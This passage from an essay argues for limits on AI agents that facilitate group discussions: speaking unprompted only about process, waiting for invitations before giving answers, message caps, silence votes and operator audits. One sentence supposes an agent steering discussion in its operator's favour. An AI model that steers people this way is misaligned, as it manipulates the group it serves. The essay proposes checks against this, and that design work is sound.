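Supporters of AI facilitation object that strict limits would silence the agents that help most, because groups that are about to make a mistake rarely ask for help. If none of the groups in the hiring experiment would have asked, about 11 more of every 46 would have missed the right answer under an invitation-only rule.

But that facilitator already worked under tight limits and didn't have the candidates' ratings. So the experiment supports letting an agent help unprompted with how a group discusses a question, but not letting it volunteer its own answer.

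The best combination of limits would use that distinction. Without an invitation, the agent could ask what a quiet member knows, question an early agreement or correct a serious factual mistake. Before offering recommendations, polls or its own research, it would signal that it wants to speak and wait for an invitation, which would cover one message. A modest cap on its messages would protect the group's time, and labels on those messages and a private vote to silence the agent would let members hold it to these rules. The operator would not use engagement metrics in designing the agent, and would run trials in which the agent stays silent to find out whether it helps.

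This rule would give up some benefits. Claude would have to wait for Priya or Devon to accept its offer before investigating their bug, and they might lose an hour. A work team that trusts its agent could relax the rule after a trial period.

An agent that is free to manage a discussion could still steer it in its operator's favour. Auditors should therefore check whom it calls on and which proposals it challenges, and members should be able to correct its summaries with one tap. When the family starts talking about dinner, the assistant could still ask whether anyone has a place in mind, but it would hide its list of restaurants until someone asked to see it.
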